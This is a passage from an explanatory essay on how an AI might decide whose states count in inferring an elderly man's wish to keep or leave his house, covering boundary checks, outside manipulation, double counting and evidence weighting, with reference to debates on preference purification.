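Equal weights are a simplification. A real mind is not an average of its parts, and none of the philosophers who would include a diary say how much it should count. The weights matter a lot, since the diary would need only a little over 3 per cent of the total weight to raise the score from the brain's 49 to above 50. Including the daughter leaves the answer at "stay" if the diary is also inside the boundary, but without the diary the score is (49 + 30)/2 = 39.5, and the AI helps him move.

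### Checking a proposed boundary

An investigator who can't prove that a boundary is correct can still check whether moving it changes the answer. The man's answer does change, from "stay" to "move" and back again. Suppose the investigator also asks how strongly he wants a bedroom to himself, and gets 95 when he is calm, 93 when he is stressed, 97 from the diary and 94 from the daughter. Every boundary gives a similar score, so the AI can act on this preference without knowing which boundary is correct.

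Agreement of this kind isn't proof. Every boundary in the table includes the man's brain, so if a salesman has spent months frightening him about living alone, all of them may reflect the salesman's influence. Disagreement can be informative too. Scores of 55 and 49 both indicate that he is close to undecided. An AI shouldn't sell his house over a six-point difference, but it could suggest that he rent the flat for a month.

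Another check is whether an outsider could change the answer by editing something inside the boundary, as with the forged diary entry. A stranger who wanted the man to move could write any number below 51 in the diary. Outsiders could also influence his bodily states. If he were stressed on only 20 per cent of days, the average over those states would be 51, and a property developer could bring it down to 49 by pestering him until he was stressed on 30 per cent. With the diary and the daughter inside the boundary, she could bring the total down from 53 to 49.7 by exaggerating and lowering her own score from 30 to 20.

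No boundary is completely safe from interference, so it is more useful to compare how easy each change would be and whether the man would notice it. He would probably notice the developer's calls, but he might miss a change to the diary because he might never reread it.

The investigator should also check whether any opinion is counted twice. The daughter's would be if the AI later gave her a say of her own. The opinion in the diary might be too, if the man rereads it on calm days and his 55 already reflects what he finds there. Averaging the two would then count the same opinion again.

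### Who has to accept the boundary?

It also seems reasonable to ask whether the man would accept the boundary. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a cautious form of preference purification, says people can affirm or dispute an account of what matters most to them. In his example, someone who cares about health and regrets eating too much sugar really prefers fruit to cake.

In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply by asking "who or what is 'the agent'?" They imagine Joe looking in the mirror at his growing waistline and regretting the cake. But when he is hungry in the cafeteria, Joe thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict about their resolutions. If he hadn't brought enough money for the cake, he would regret having to eat the fruit. If we asked him which situation shows his true self, his answer might depend on where he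 was at the time.

For the retired man, the choice of boundary partly determines whose answer counts. On calm days he may say that his calm judgement should decide. On stressed days he may say that he takes the stairs seriously only when he is stressed. His diary might contain "Trust what I write here, not what I say when I'm tired." If his brain, his diary and his daughter were each given a third of the weight, the diary and the daughter together could outweigh his brain on whether they were part of his mind.

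A boundary is a poor choice if the system inside it rejects it, but several boundaries might pass this test, each approved by a different system. The test is stricter if the investigator also asks the systems inside the other boundaries whether they accept the boundary being tested. The man's brain is inside every boundary in the table, so a sensible minimum is to ask him directly, on both calm and stressed days. If he says both times that his daughter doesn't speak for him, her opinion that she does shouldn't override his.

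If his answers differ, this check can't choose between them. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes economists' methods by the principle they use to infer from people's behaviour which preferences should count. Some methods rely on context-independence, the principle that the right answer shouldn't vary with the context. Others rely on consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices have authority. The two principles conflict for a man whose view of his true self changes with his mood. An AI could follow the view he holds each day, or it could hold him to one view that he rejects on some days.

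### Decisions, evidence and benefit

The scores in the table are hard to interpret because each combines answers to three separate questions: what produces the man's decisions, what is evidence of his values, and whose good the AI should serve.

His brain produces his decisions, whatever state his body is in. Other people may make some decisions about his life. If his daughter had legal authority over his property and sold the house, she would have made the decision, but his own wish to stay or leave would not have changed.

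The diary may tell an investigator something about his values even if it has no part in his decisions. In that case, its weight should depend on how accurate it is. Suppose the investigator's reading of his brain, 49, is typically wrong by 5 points. The diary's 80 is typically wrong by 20, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, because what he writes depends on his mood that evening. If the two errors are independent and neither source is consistently too high or too low, a standard method weights each source by one divided by the square of its typical error. The brain reading then gets 16 times the weight of the diary, and the estimate is

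(16 × 49 + 80) / 17 ≈ 50.8.

If a stranger changes the entry to 20, the estimate falls by 3.5 points to about 47.3, compared with a fall of 30 points when the diary was inside the boundary with equal weight. The forgery still changes the answer, but only because the man was so close to undecided.

If a better scan reduced the brain reading's typical error to 1 point, the brain reading would get 400 times the diary's weight. The estimate with the genuine entry would be about 49.1. The diary matters less as the brain reading improves, because the investigator was using it only to guess what was in the man's head. If the diary were a component of his decision-making system, a better brain scan would be no reason to reduce its weight.

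Knowing exactly what the man wants might not be enough to know what would be good for him. Infante and colleagues, describing Hausman's view, note that people's preferences can reflect concern for others, and that benefiting others may not add to their own well-being. The man may find the house lonely and want to keep it only so that his daughter can inherit it. An AI that helped him stay would be doing what he wants but leaving him somewhat less comfortable, and someone would have to decide whether the AI should do that.

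The daughter's own good matters whether or not she is part of his decision-making system. She has heard him talk about the house for forty years, so she may also be the best witness to his wishes. The investigator should weigh her 30 as evidence, like the diary, if it is an estimate of what he wants, but count it among her own preferences if it is what she wants for herself.
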